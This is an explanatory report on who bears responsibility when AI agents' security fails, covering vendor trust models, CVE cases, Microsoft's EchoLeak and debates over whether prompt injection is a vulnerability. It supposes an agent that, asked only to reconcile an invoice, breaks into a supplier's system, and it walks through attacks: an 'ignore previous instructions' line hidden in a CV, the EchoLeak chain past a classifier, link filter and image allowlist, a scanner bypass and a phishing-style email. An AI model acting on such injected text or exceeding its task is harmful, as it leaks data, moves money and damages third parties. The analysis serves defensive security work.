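# Who is responsible when an AI agent's security fails: software vulnerabilities, misuse by authorised users, prompt injection and social engineering

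## Who is involved when an AI agent's security fails, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line, that let it act for someone. A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, so by itself it only produces text. With tools, it can send messages, alter files and move money, and companies now let agents do these things with the companies' own accounts and passwords.

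When an agent causes a loss, it is often unclear who is responsible. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and the business that installed it decided what the agent could access. The harm may have started with an employee's instruction or a stranger's email. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, toolmakers and users. That is a reasonable starting point, but shared responsibility is hard to enforce until someone divides it, and the right division depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

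### How an agent acts

A firm of 20 people might connect an agent to its email and let it pay invoices of up to $50,000. An employee asks it to pay the invoices that came in this week. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the product's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools into a single text and passes it to the model. The model will probably output a tool call, a short structured request, for instance to search the mailbox for invoices. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the text. The model processes the longer text and outputs another tool call, perhaps to make a payment, and the cycle continues until it outputs an answer instead of a tool call.

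By the second round, the model reads the employee's request and the words of whoever wrote those emails as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, or they can mark outside content as data. These measures make an attack harder, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction.

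The payment goes out under the firm's authority. The bank receives valid credentials and cannot see the text that led the model to request the transfer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who asked for the task, the component that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A valid credential is therefore weak evidence that the request was authorised. On this account, the check should establish whose authority the agent is using at the moment of the tool call, and for which task. The company whose code carries out the call is well placed to make that check. For most tools this is the company that built the application, though Anthropic runs a few, such as web search, on its own servers.

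### Who controls what

The model developer is the company that trains the language model. It influences how easily outside text can divert the model, and it is usually best placed to know the model's weaknesses. The vendor is the company or project that builds and supplies the agent product. It chooses the harness, the bundled tools, the default settings and when the agent stops for a person's approval. A company that sells an agent built on its own model is both the developer and the vendor.

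The operator installs or deploys the agent, sets its permissions and decides who may use it. In the example, the operator is the firm, which set the $50,000 limit. A user is anyone the operator allows to give the agent instructions. In a small business, the owner may well be both. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the more permissions a user has granted, the more damage a failure can do.

An attacker starts with no control over any of this, so they have to find a flaw in the software or write something that the agent or one of its users will read. The injured third party, such as a supplier whose computers the agent damages, usually has the least say and may have no contract with the companies behind the agent. But the Forum gives merchants and websites that agents visit a part in security, since they may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

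Published frameworks divide these roles differently. The Forum's "deployer" serves an agent to users, and could be either the vendor or the operator as defined here. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has eight roles, including data suppliers and companies that host models. The finer division matters when a large organisation assembles its own system from many suppliers. A 20-person firm that buys a finished product will probably deal with one vendor and never learn who the others are.

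### Flaws, misuse, injection and deception

A security boundary is a restriction that a system is meant to enforce, such as a login check or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach). A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross such a boundary. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, use a somewhat wider definition. It includes conditions that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", normally with some security impact, such as greater access for an attacker. People can disagree about what an agent's implicit policy covers, because few operators have written down everything they expect an agent to refuse.

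Authorised misuse is harmful use of an agent by someone who was entitled to use it, and it involves no breach of a security boundary. Employers have long had the same problem with their staff, known as insider threat. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes this as the use of authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Insider threat is the broader category because it includes unwitting harm. An employee fooled by a fraudster, for example, could count as an unwitting insider as well as a victim of deception.

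Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text in, and indirect when the text is in content the agent reads. In David C's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve an interview, and the model obeys. The harm can be much greater with an agent. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email whose hidden text directs an agent to gather sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Vendors dispute whether prompt injection is a vulnerability.

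Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or approval. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards institute, also defines the target as "an individual" and includes deception that leads to fraud. Agents have given fraudsters a new opportunity for such deception through approval prompts, which are requests for a person to confirm an agent's action before the software carries it out.

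### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers called part of this problem the "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

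Hardy found no one obviously to blame. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers granted the extra permission. Making the compiler check file names would not have solved much, since users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which authority it was using for which file. He favoured a design based on capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so users could pass the compiler only permissions they already held.

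Tymshare ran the operating system, set the compiler's permissions and owned the billing records, so it could settle the question of blame internally. With an AI agent, three different companies may supply the model, build the product and set the permissions.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using that authority for someone who lacks it. In *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft but was writing in his own name, applied the term to an agent that mistakes a web page's text for its user's instructions and spends the user's money. The term fits agents well, though not perfectly. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data, it is unclear which party a traditional confused deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the party it serves intended. This matters in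 practice because David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", which leaves designers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. Hardy's remedy can still limit what an agent is able to reach, but it does not help the model identify which sentence in an email to disregard.

A legitimate user can also exploit a deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a logged-in user who asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The user isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, so if it complies, the user gets information the organisation had denied them. In authorised misuse, by contrast, the user abuses a power the organisation did grant. A small firm that gives everyone access to one agent may never have decided whether it meant to grant them everything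 the agent can do.

### One loss, five ways

Suppose that the 20-person firm's agent, which reads email and can pay invoices up to $50,000, is at the centre of a $40,000 loss. The loss could have come about in any of these ways:

- Variant A: The login check on the agent's control page is broken. An outsider gets past it and commands the agent to pay him. This is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.
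- Variant B: An employee whom the firm allows to order payments through the agent orders one to himself. This is authorised misuse, and every technical check has worked as designed.
- Variant C: A fraudster emails an invoice containing text that the agent obeys, and the agent pays. This is indirect prompt injection, and no employee need ever have seen the email.
- Variant D: The agent stops and displays an approval prompt. A fraudster has persuaded an employee that the payment is genuine, and the employee presses "approve". This is social engineering.
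- Variant E: An employee tells the agent only to reconcile an invoice, that is, to check it against the firm's records. The agent breaks into the supplier's system and does $40,000 of damage there. Nobody attacked the agent and nobody told it to break in.

In the first four variants, the bank sees much the same payment, below the limit and made with the firm's credentials. Distinguishing the variants requires other evidence, such as login records, the text the model processed and a log of who approved what. A firm that keeps none of these records may be unable to show which failure it suffered. The variants can also combine, for example if text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to show an employee a misleading approval prompt.

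Variant E differs from the others in that the agent harms a supplier while pursuing a harmless request in a way its user did not intend. The supplier bears the damage, at least at first, and the $50,000 limit offers no protection because it caps only payments. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is mainly about attacks, but it also covers this kind of harm. Many of the same controls apply. For example, a sandbox that stops an agent from reaching a supplier's network on an attacker's instructions would also stop it from doing so unprompted.

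### What "who is responsible?" asks

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of "responsible". Someone responsible for an event may have been a cause of it, have had a duty connected with it because of their role, be legally liable for it, or deserve moral blame for it.

Causation alone rules out few of the parties involved. Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible if the actor contributed a necessary element to a set of conditions sufficient for the event. In variant C, the fraudster's email would pass this test, and so might the model's susceptibility to injected text, the vendor's choice not to require approval and the firm's choice of a high limit. The literature calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence an outcome that it is very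 hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. The agent is also a cause, but Porter and colleagues take it that an AI system cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise, which leaves people and institutions as the candidates.

Responsibility for a security failure raises four practical questions: who must fix it, who must warn others, who must prevent such failures, and who must pay. The first three are duties that come with a role, while who pays depends on liability and contract.

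- Who must fix it? This depends on who is able to change whatever failed. In variant B there may be nothing in the software to change.
- Who had to warn of it? The answer turns on who knew of the danger, or ought to have known, and whom they could reach.
- Who should have prevented it? This is about control before the loss, and several parties may have had some.
- Who pays? Law, contracts and insurance policies decide this, and the cost can land on someone who did nothing wrong, such as an insurer that accepted the risk for a premium.

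Different parties can be responsible for different parts of the same failure. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database because of a prompt injection. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The application's developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach and for responding to the incident. Without such a division, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame its customer and the application team to blame the limits of the model.

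CoSAI's principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party is attractive because it makes clear who is responsible for each repair. But the framework is voluntary and works best when the parties have agreed to it beforehand, which a small firm buying a finished agent can seldom insist on. The principle also doesn't determine who compensates the people whose data the chatbot exposed.

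## What do the makers of agents count as a vulnerability?

When someone reports a security problem in an agent, the vendor has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. If so, the vendor's developers usually prepare a fix in private and publish an advisory, a notice telling operators which versions have the flaw. If not, the developers may still fix the problem as an ordinary bug, but operators may hear nothing about it and must manage any remaining risk themselves.

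Two open-source projects, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, have published trust models that explain how they decide what counts as a vulnerability. Both use what could be called a boundary test, in which a report describes a vulnerability only if it shows somebody crossing a boundary that the project has committed to enforcing. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks reporters for "demonstrated impact tied to OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries". Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, asks them to state which boundary the attack crosses.

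Suppose text on a web page leads an agent to delete a folder. If the operator had let the agent work anywhere on the computer, the agent only used access it already had, and the report fails the test. But if the operator had put the agent in a sandbox that excluded the folder, the sandbox failed and the vendor has something to fix. The loss is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as a vulnerability depends largely on what the vendor promised to prevent.

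### OpenClaw: one boundary per gateway

OpenClaw can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, and send messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack. People reach it through a gateway, a program that checks users' identities and passes their messages to the agent. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers set one trust boundary per gateway. An outsider who gets past the gateway's login check has crossed that boundary. Anyone the operator lets in is on the trusted side, and OpenClaw does not promise to protect trusted users from one another.

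Everyone who can message an agent shares all the authority the operator has delegated to it. If a small firm's agent can pay invoices, an intern in the staff chat can order a payment as easily as the owner can. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read and search every other agent's conversations on the same gateway, including those with other users. An operator can narrow these settings and give colleagues different roles, but the maintainers describe the roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts.

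Under the heading "Not vulnerabilities by design", OpenClaw lists reports that it normally closes without action. These include prompt injection that does not also bypass a tool policy, a login check or a sandbox, and complaints that one user of a shared gateway can read another's conversations. The *Security Policy*, an earlier text from 2026, also excludes reports that depend on editing the agent's memory files, because OpenClaw regards anyone who can edit them as a trusted operator. Plugins run as trusted code, so a malicious plugin that the operator chose to install is not a flaw in OpenClaw.

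The maintainers reason that most failures are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise operators to decide who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model. The model is not a "trusted principal", a party whose authority the system accepts. OpenClaw can therefore have a boundary between the model and its operator as well as one between outsiders and the gateway. A control can also be a boundary against one party and only a guardrail against another.

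OpenClaw introduced an out-of-scope list on 30 January 2026. An early version had three entries, one of which was "Prompt injection attacks". On its face, that wording would have excluded even an injection that broke out of a sandbox. By March, OpenClaw had narrowed the entry to prompt injection without a boundary bypass.

The maintainers have also changed their description of who may share a gateway. The *Security Policy* assumed "one trusted operator" and recommended one user per machine, though it accepted a company-wide agent if all the staff were within the same trust boundary and used it only for business. The current trust model supports "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", so a 20-person firm sharing an agent is now a supported use rather than a tolerated exception. But the firm is now responsible for the claim that its employees trust each other, and an employee who steals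 through the agent still counts as a trusted user.

### Hermes Agent: only the operating system

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* sets a different boundary: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." An adversarial LLM is a language model working against its operator, for instance because it has obeyed injected text. The operating system limits which files and network connections a program can use, whatever text the model produces.

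Nous Research regards everything inside Hermes that checks the model's output as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often helps but sometimes fails. One of these is the approval gate, which compares shell commands with a list of dangerous patterns and refers any matches to the operator. Because the shell is a full programming language, there are endless ways to write a command with the same effect, and no list can include them all. Nous Research expects the gate to catch "cooperative-mode mistakes, not adversarial output". It might stop an agent from deleting the wrong directory by mistake, but it will not reliably stop one that is following an attacker's instructions.

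Operators who want a real boundary have two options. They can run the agent's shell commands and file operations in a container (a type of sandbox) or on a remote machine, although plugins and some other code will still run on the host, the computer that runs Hermes. Or they can put the whole agent in a sandbox. Nous Research supports the full sandbox for agents that read material the operator does not control, such as web pages and incoming email.

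By default, however, Hermes runs commands directly on the host. An operator who keeps that default while the agent reads untrusted input is "operating outside the supported security posture". Reading email is one of the obvious uses of an agent, so a firm that keeps the default could end up outside that posture just by connecting its inbox.

Nous Research accepts reports of an attacker escaping from one of these isolation arrangements, of an outsider giving the agent work without being on the operator's list of permitted callers, and of credentials leaking through a mechanism that should have stopped them. Bypasses of the approval gate and the other heuristics are out of scope. The company welcomes them as ordinary bug reports but does not issue advisories for them, so an operator who follows only the advisories would not learn that someone had found a way to bypass the gate.

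### How the test works on actual reports

OpenClaw's agents can change some of the gateway's settings through a built-in tool. Other settings are off limits because they control things like how commands run and where credentials go. The maintainers updated the list of protected settings by hand, and some sensitive new settings were left off it, so agents could change them. A model that followed injected instructions could have rewritten those settings, and the changes could have survived a restart.

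OpenClaw's advisory on the flaw, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, appeared on 5 May 2026. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists it as *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026). The maintainers rated the flaw high even though only the gateway's owner had access to the tool. They reasoned that OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted and that the guard on settings was "the explicit model-to-operator boundary". Prompt injection can therefore be part of a vulnerability, provided it lets the attacker cross a boundary.

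OpenClaw fixed the flaw by replacing the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, and the software now rejects every other change. Nous Research could hardly do the same for shell commands without making the shell much less useful. This probably explains part of the difference between the two projects. A product has a limited number of settings, so its developers can write a guard that covers all of them and reasonably promise that it will work.

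CVE-2026-22172 did not involve the language model and would have been a vulnerability in almost any networked program. When a client program connects to an OpenClaw gateway, it declares its "scopes", which are labels for what it may do. For certain connections that used a shared password or token, the gateway accepted this declaration without checking it, so the client could claim an administrator's powers. In the project's advisory of 13 March 2026, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026), the maintainers wrote that this "crossed the intended authorization boundary". OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and names the security firm VulnCheck as the assigner of the CVE number.

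Even so, the maintainers had to decide which promise applied, because an attacker needed the shared password to exploit the flaw, and the *Security Policy* treats anyone who logs in to a gateway as a trusted operator. *OpenClaw*, by the software security company Corgea, describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-53821, in deployments where a separate proxy server vouches for each user. There too, the gateway accepted permissions that users had declared for themselves. But the maintainers said the problem did not apply to control-page sessions that use a shared secret, because OpenClaw trusts those "by design". If a firm gives all its employees one password for the control page, the software therefore enforces no boundary between them.

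CVE-2026-9353 is harder to classify. It concerns skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions, and often code, for a particular task. Hermes has a scanner called Skills Guard that looks for suspicious phrases in a skill before installation. Eric-i (2026), in *NousResearch hermes-agent 2026.4.23 Injection (CWE-74)*, reported that inserting extra words into some of these phrases got them past the scanner. Eric-i sent the report on 24 April 2026 to VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers. VulDB accepted it on 23 May and published the CVE record the next day.

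GCVE's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) lists a score of 7.3 (high) on one version of the standard severity scale and 6.9 (medium) on a newer version. Both scores are based on the attack needing no action by a user. This seems to overstate how easy the attack is, since an operator would normally have to install the malicious skill.

Under Nous Research's current policy, this is clearly not a vulnerability. The policy calls Skills Guard "a review aid" and excludes bypasses of it by name. But the company seems to have adopted that wording after Eric-i's report. The 18 April 2026 version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) called the approval system "a core security boundary". It did not describe Skills Guard as a boundary, but it did not list scanner bypasses among its exclusions either. It gave installed skills the same trust as the operator's own code and advised operators to review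 the scanner's findings before installing one. An analysis dated 31 May by Open Agent AI Security (2026) already used the newer policy's terms to describe Hermes, so the policy probably changed between those dates. Eric-i most likely submitted the report under a policy that left the question open, and it is unclear which version was in force when VulDB published the record.

VulDB's decision is defensible because the CVE Program's definition covers implicit security policies and an operator might well assume that a skill is safe once it has passed the scanner. But Nous Research had told operators to review skills themselves, and a tool that helps with a review does not guarantee its result.

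According to the CVE record, Nous Research never responded to the person who reported the problem. Yet Nous Research's release notes of 28 May, *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026), include a change to "harden Skills Guard multi-word prompt patterns" and credit it to the account that published the write-up of the bypass. The project had fixed the weakness as a routine improvement, which is how its newer policy handles such reports. Outside databases issued the warning instead. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026), an entry in a database that companies use to check the software they depend on, recommends upgrading to version 0.15.0.

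Outsiders have since assigned at least one more CVE number to behaviour that may not count as a vulnerability under Nous Research's policy. OSV's *CVE-2026-82020* (2026) records that VulnCheck assigned that number in August 2026 to a way of making Hermes overwrite its credential store without triggering the file's protection. The newer policy appears to exclude such reports when the agent is allowed to use the shell freely, because a shell command could reach the same file.

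### Can a maker define a problem away?

Vendors that draw their own security boundaries can reduce their number of vulnerabilities by promising less. For example, OpenClaw's agent can by default run commands on the host without asking anyone, and the maintainers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). A critic could reply that an agent that reads strangers' messages and can run any command on its owner's computer is dangerous as supplied, whether or not the maintainers intended it to work that way. New users are also the least likely to have studied the trust model before they accept the default.

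OpenClaw's other statements strengthen the objection. As of May 2026, the project's trust page said that the software denied commands by default unless they were on an approved list, and that it would prompt the user for approval. The maintainers may have changed the default later, or one of the two accounts may have been wrong. Either way, an operator who relied on the trust page would have expected an approval step that the documented default omits. OpenClaw's *Security* still describes the defaults as "conservative", although its examples mostly concern who can reach the agent rather than what it can do.

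Hermes's documentation has a similar inconsistency. Nous Research introduces its user guide, *Security*, as covering "every security boundary" and gives command approval as the first example, but under the policy the approval gate is not a boundary. Later in the guide, Nous Research advises operators to rely on operating-system permissions and isolation for containment, and explains that Hermes skips the checks for dangerous commands inside a container because the container is the real boundary. A careful reader could work out which controls to rely on, but many operators will read only the part about approvals.

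Vendors have some good reasons to draw a fixed line around what counts as a vulnerability. Without one, every unwise action by an agent could become a security report, and serious flaws would wait in the same queue. OpenClaw's maintainers ask for evidence that a boundary was crossed partly because automated AI scanners produce so many findings. The maintainers also have limited resources to sort reports. They describe OpenClaw as "a labor of love", and neither project runs a bug bounty.

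When Nous Research stopped calling its approval system a core security boundary, it told operators more accurately where their protection comes from. Had it kept the claim, operators would have relied on a check that a determined attacker can evade. But the change also reduced what operators could ask of the company. Under the April policy, prompt injection counted as a vulnerability if it led to "a concrete bypass of the approval system". The newer policy excludes the same attack, and the company could make this change without altering the software.

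Hermes's newer policy includes one standard that Nous Research does not fully control. The company accepts reports of behaviour contrary to its policy, its documentation or "reasonable operator expectations". A reporter might argue that the user guide leads operators to expect that the approval gate cannot be bypassed. That argument would probably fail, because the policy excludes bypasses of the gate by name and Nous Research judges what is reasonable. The "reasonable operator expectations" standard is more likely to help someone reporting behaviour that nobody thought to exclude.

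Vendors are not the only ones who decide what counts as a vulnerability. VulDB and VulnCheck assigned CVE numbers without adopting Nous Research's boundaries, and EU law has its own definition. The boundary test is a sensible way to decide which reports need an urgent, private fix, but a much weaker guide to who was at fault for a loss, because a vendor can choose a risky default and document it without breaking any promise.

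### The broken login and the poisoned invoice

OpenClaw and Hermes would both call the broken login check in variant A of the $40,000 loss a vulnerability. OpenClaw would do so because the outsider bypassed the gateway's authentication, and Hermes because someone outside the permitted set of callers gave the agent work. The vendor should fix the flaw and warn other operators. On its trust page, OpenClaw set a target of seven days for fixing a critical flaw such as a login bypass.

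But the firm may have contributed to the loss. Both projects tell operators not to expose the agent to the public internet without further protection, and OpenClaw's *Security Policy* puts "Public Internet Exposure" out of scope without qualification. If the outsider reached the control page from the public internet, the vendor could point to that warning, but it would still have to fix the broken login check.

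In variant C, the agent obeys text in a fraudster's invoice. Nobody bypasses a login check or breaks out of a sandbox, and the payment is below the firm's limit. OpenClaw would close the report as prompt injection without a boundary bypass. Nous Research would probably do the same, and if the firm was running Hermes on its default settings, Nous could add that it never supported reading incoming email that way. Even a full sandbox might not have prevented the loss, because an agent that pays invoices needs access to the payment service.

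Fairly small changes to the facts would change the classification. If the injected text had first made an OpenClaw agent rewrite one of its protected settings, the case would resemble GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr and OpenClaw would have a vulnerability to fix. If a Hermes agent had made the payment with a shell command that the approval gate should have stopped, the classification would depend on the date of the report, because Nous Research's policy of 18 April covered such a bypass and the policy that replaced it does not.

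## Is prompt injection a vulnerability, a design weakness or social engineering?

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by the harm it does. Unlike OpenClaw and Nous Research, it would probably call the poisoned invoice in variant C a critical vulnerability if the attack happened in one of its own products, such as Copilot, an assistant that reads customers' email and files.

Others take neither approach. Some bug hunters see prompt injection as a way to reach a flaw rather than a flaw in itself. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees it as a lasting weakness of language models, and OpenAI sees it as social engineering aimed at a machine. The label affects whom people expect to act. They expect a vendor to repair a vulnerability, but they may expect buyers to work around a design weakness, and they often blame social engineering on the person who fell for it.

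### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* explains how the company's security team rates reports about its AI products. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on their behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating drops to important. These ratings are guidelines, and the team also considers how easy the attack is.

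Microsoft does not regard it as a vulnerability when someone extracts a service's system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model. Presumably a vendor should assume that these instructions will leak and keep secrets out of them. Microsoft does treat extracting another user's confidential messages to the model as a vulnerability, and rates its severity as important.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability when it has a security effect, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Microsoft reasons that influence on a model's output cannot be the test, because people put text into a model in order to influence its output. For example, a line on a web page might lead an assistant to write a more flattering summary of the page without harming anyone's security.

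This test gives a vendor less room than the boundary test does to deny that a problem is a vulnerability. Each tool added to an agent gives injected text another way to do harm, which adds to the list of possible vulnerabilities whatever the vendor has promised. Microsoft still has some discretion, because it wrote the table and reserves the right to classify anything the table leaves out.

### EchoLeak

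EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met Microsoft's test. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how a single email could have made Copilot send a company's confidential information to an outsider. The attacker did not need an account at the company. The victim only had to ask Copilot a work question later that led it to retrieve the email along with internal files.

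One of the three safeguards the attack had to get past was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which Microsoft used to spot injected instructions in incoming content. The Aim Security researchers who devised the attack worded their email like a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

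Copilot then put the confidential details inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links missed one of the formats in which Copilot could write them. The victim would still have had to click on the link, so the researchers removed that step by presenting the address as the location of an image. The chat window loaded images automatically, and loading this one would send the data.

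The last safeguard was a list of approved websites from which the window could load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so it could relay the data to the attacker's server.

Aim Security reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. There was no evidence that criminals had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral call the flaw critical, and a data leak that needs no click would also be rated critical under Microsoft's table.

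Of the three safeguards, only the classifier involved recognising injected instructions. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web security, so Microsoft could repair them without teaching the model to tell instructions from data. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began stripping links and images of this kind from outside content. It reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, which made Copilot somewhat less useful.

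### A way to reach the flaw

EchoLeak fits Joseph Thacker's argument in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* fairly well. Thacker, who earns bug bounties by finding flaws in AI products, estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection. The injection is only the way the attack is delivered, and the developer may be unable to prevent injections.

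He imagines an assistant that reads a user's email and obeys an attacker's message. It might leak a summary of the inbox through an image, as in EchoLeak, or email the summary to the attacker, or request a web page whose address contains the summary. The injected text would be much the same each time, but the fixes are different. To prevent the image leak, the developer should stop the application from loading untrusted content. The user should have to approve the outgoing email, and the developer could limit web requests to addresses that the user supplied.

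A company that files all of these under "prompt injection" may treat them as duplicates, fix one and leave the others open. Thacker admits that he and his friends lose bounty money when this happens, but that doesn't weaken the point that a report's name should identify what developers need to fix.

However, his remedies are less secure than they may look. One of his fixes to stop images from leaking data is a strict list of trusted sites. Copilot had such a list, and the EchoLeak researchers got around it through a site on the list. A vendor can close the routes it knows about, but as long as the model follows instructions from untrusted sources, attackers can still use any route the vendor has missed.

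Thacker also makes an exception, accepting that prompt injection is probably a vulnerability in its own right when the damage is the model's wrong judgement itself. Suppose a company uses a model to read security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the model ignore a real threat. There is no tool to restrict, and if a person checked every log entry, the company would have no use for the model.

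His friend Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, thinks prompt injection should generally be treated as a vulnerability, not only in exceptional cases. He compares a language model to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even if the job requires it and nobody can do much about it. If his staff call it a vulnerability, they may consider alternatives such as a body double. Miessler fears that engineers who call prompt injection "inherent" will stop looking for designs that keep instructions and data apart.

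Miessler also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, for example, a website form and the database runs it. Security engineers call this a vulnerability because the database treats a user's data as the developer's commands. Prompt injection involves the same failure to separate data from commands, so he argues that it should be called a vulnerability too.

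Miessler is right that a flaw without a fix is still a flaw. Otherwise a vendor could avoid the label by building its product around a component that nobody knows how to repair. But he concedes that people who report bugs should demonstrate a specific attack and its effect, because bounty programmes are meant for specific problems. Much of the dispute then disappears, because Thacker is concerned with which repair a developer should make and Miessler with which risks an organisation should count.

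The security industry catalogues general types of weakness separately from particular flaws in particular products. Types of weakness have CWE numbers, such as CWE-89, which Miessler cites for SQL injection, while particular flaws have CVE numbers. Prompt injection fits this scheme quite naturally as a type of weakness, and EchoLeak is one of the vulnerabilities it has made possible.

### A weakness that may be permanent

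David C of the NCSC calls prompt injection a vulnerability, but he thinks that comparing it with SQL injection is dangerous. He worries that engineers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which specify in advance what parts of a request are data, so that the database cannot run them as commands. A language model has no such separation between data and commands, so he thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. OpenAI admitted much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

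He is also worried by the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He expects a similar pattern if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

If a risk is permanent, someone has to decide whether to accept it. David C addresses both developers and the people in an organisation who own the risk. He advises them to assume that an attacker who controls some of the text the model reads could use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code rather than another model. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

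One rule he finds attractive came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who emails an invoice has no right to move the firm's money, so an agent reading the invoice should have no such right either. The firm could still automate part of the work. For example, the model could extract the supplier's name and the amount, and ordinary code could pay only if both matched an existing order, using bank details already on file. Injected text might still corrupt the amount, but it could not change which account is paid. The drawback is that the agent cannot handle anything unusual without help.

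David C's argument suggests that vendors can be at fault for prompt injection even if nobody can fix the underlying weakness. A vendor that knows its model is confusable can hardly call an injection unforeseen, and it can still choose what the model can reach. The danger is that vendors will use the word "inherent" as an excuse, reasoning that nobody is at fault for what nobody can fix.

### Social engineering of a machine

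OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". A third party misleads the model, much as a phishing email misleads a person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison. Early attacks could be as simple as a direct order to AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article. As models stopped following such orders, attackers began to supply context and false reassurance, as fraudsters do.

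OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and lists tasks for the recipient, including finding an employee's name and address. It then claims that the recipient's assistant has full authority to retrieve such details and should submit them to a "compliance validation system", which the attacker presumably controlled. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new-employee process.

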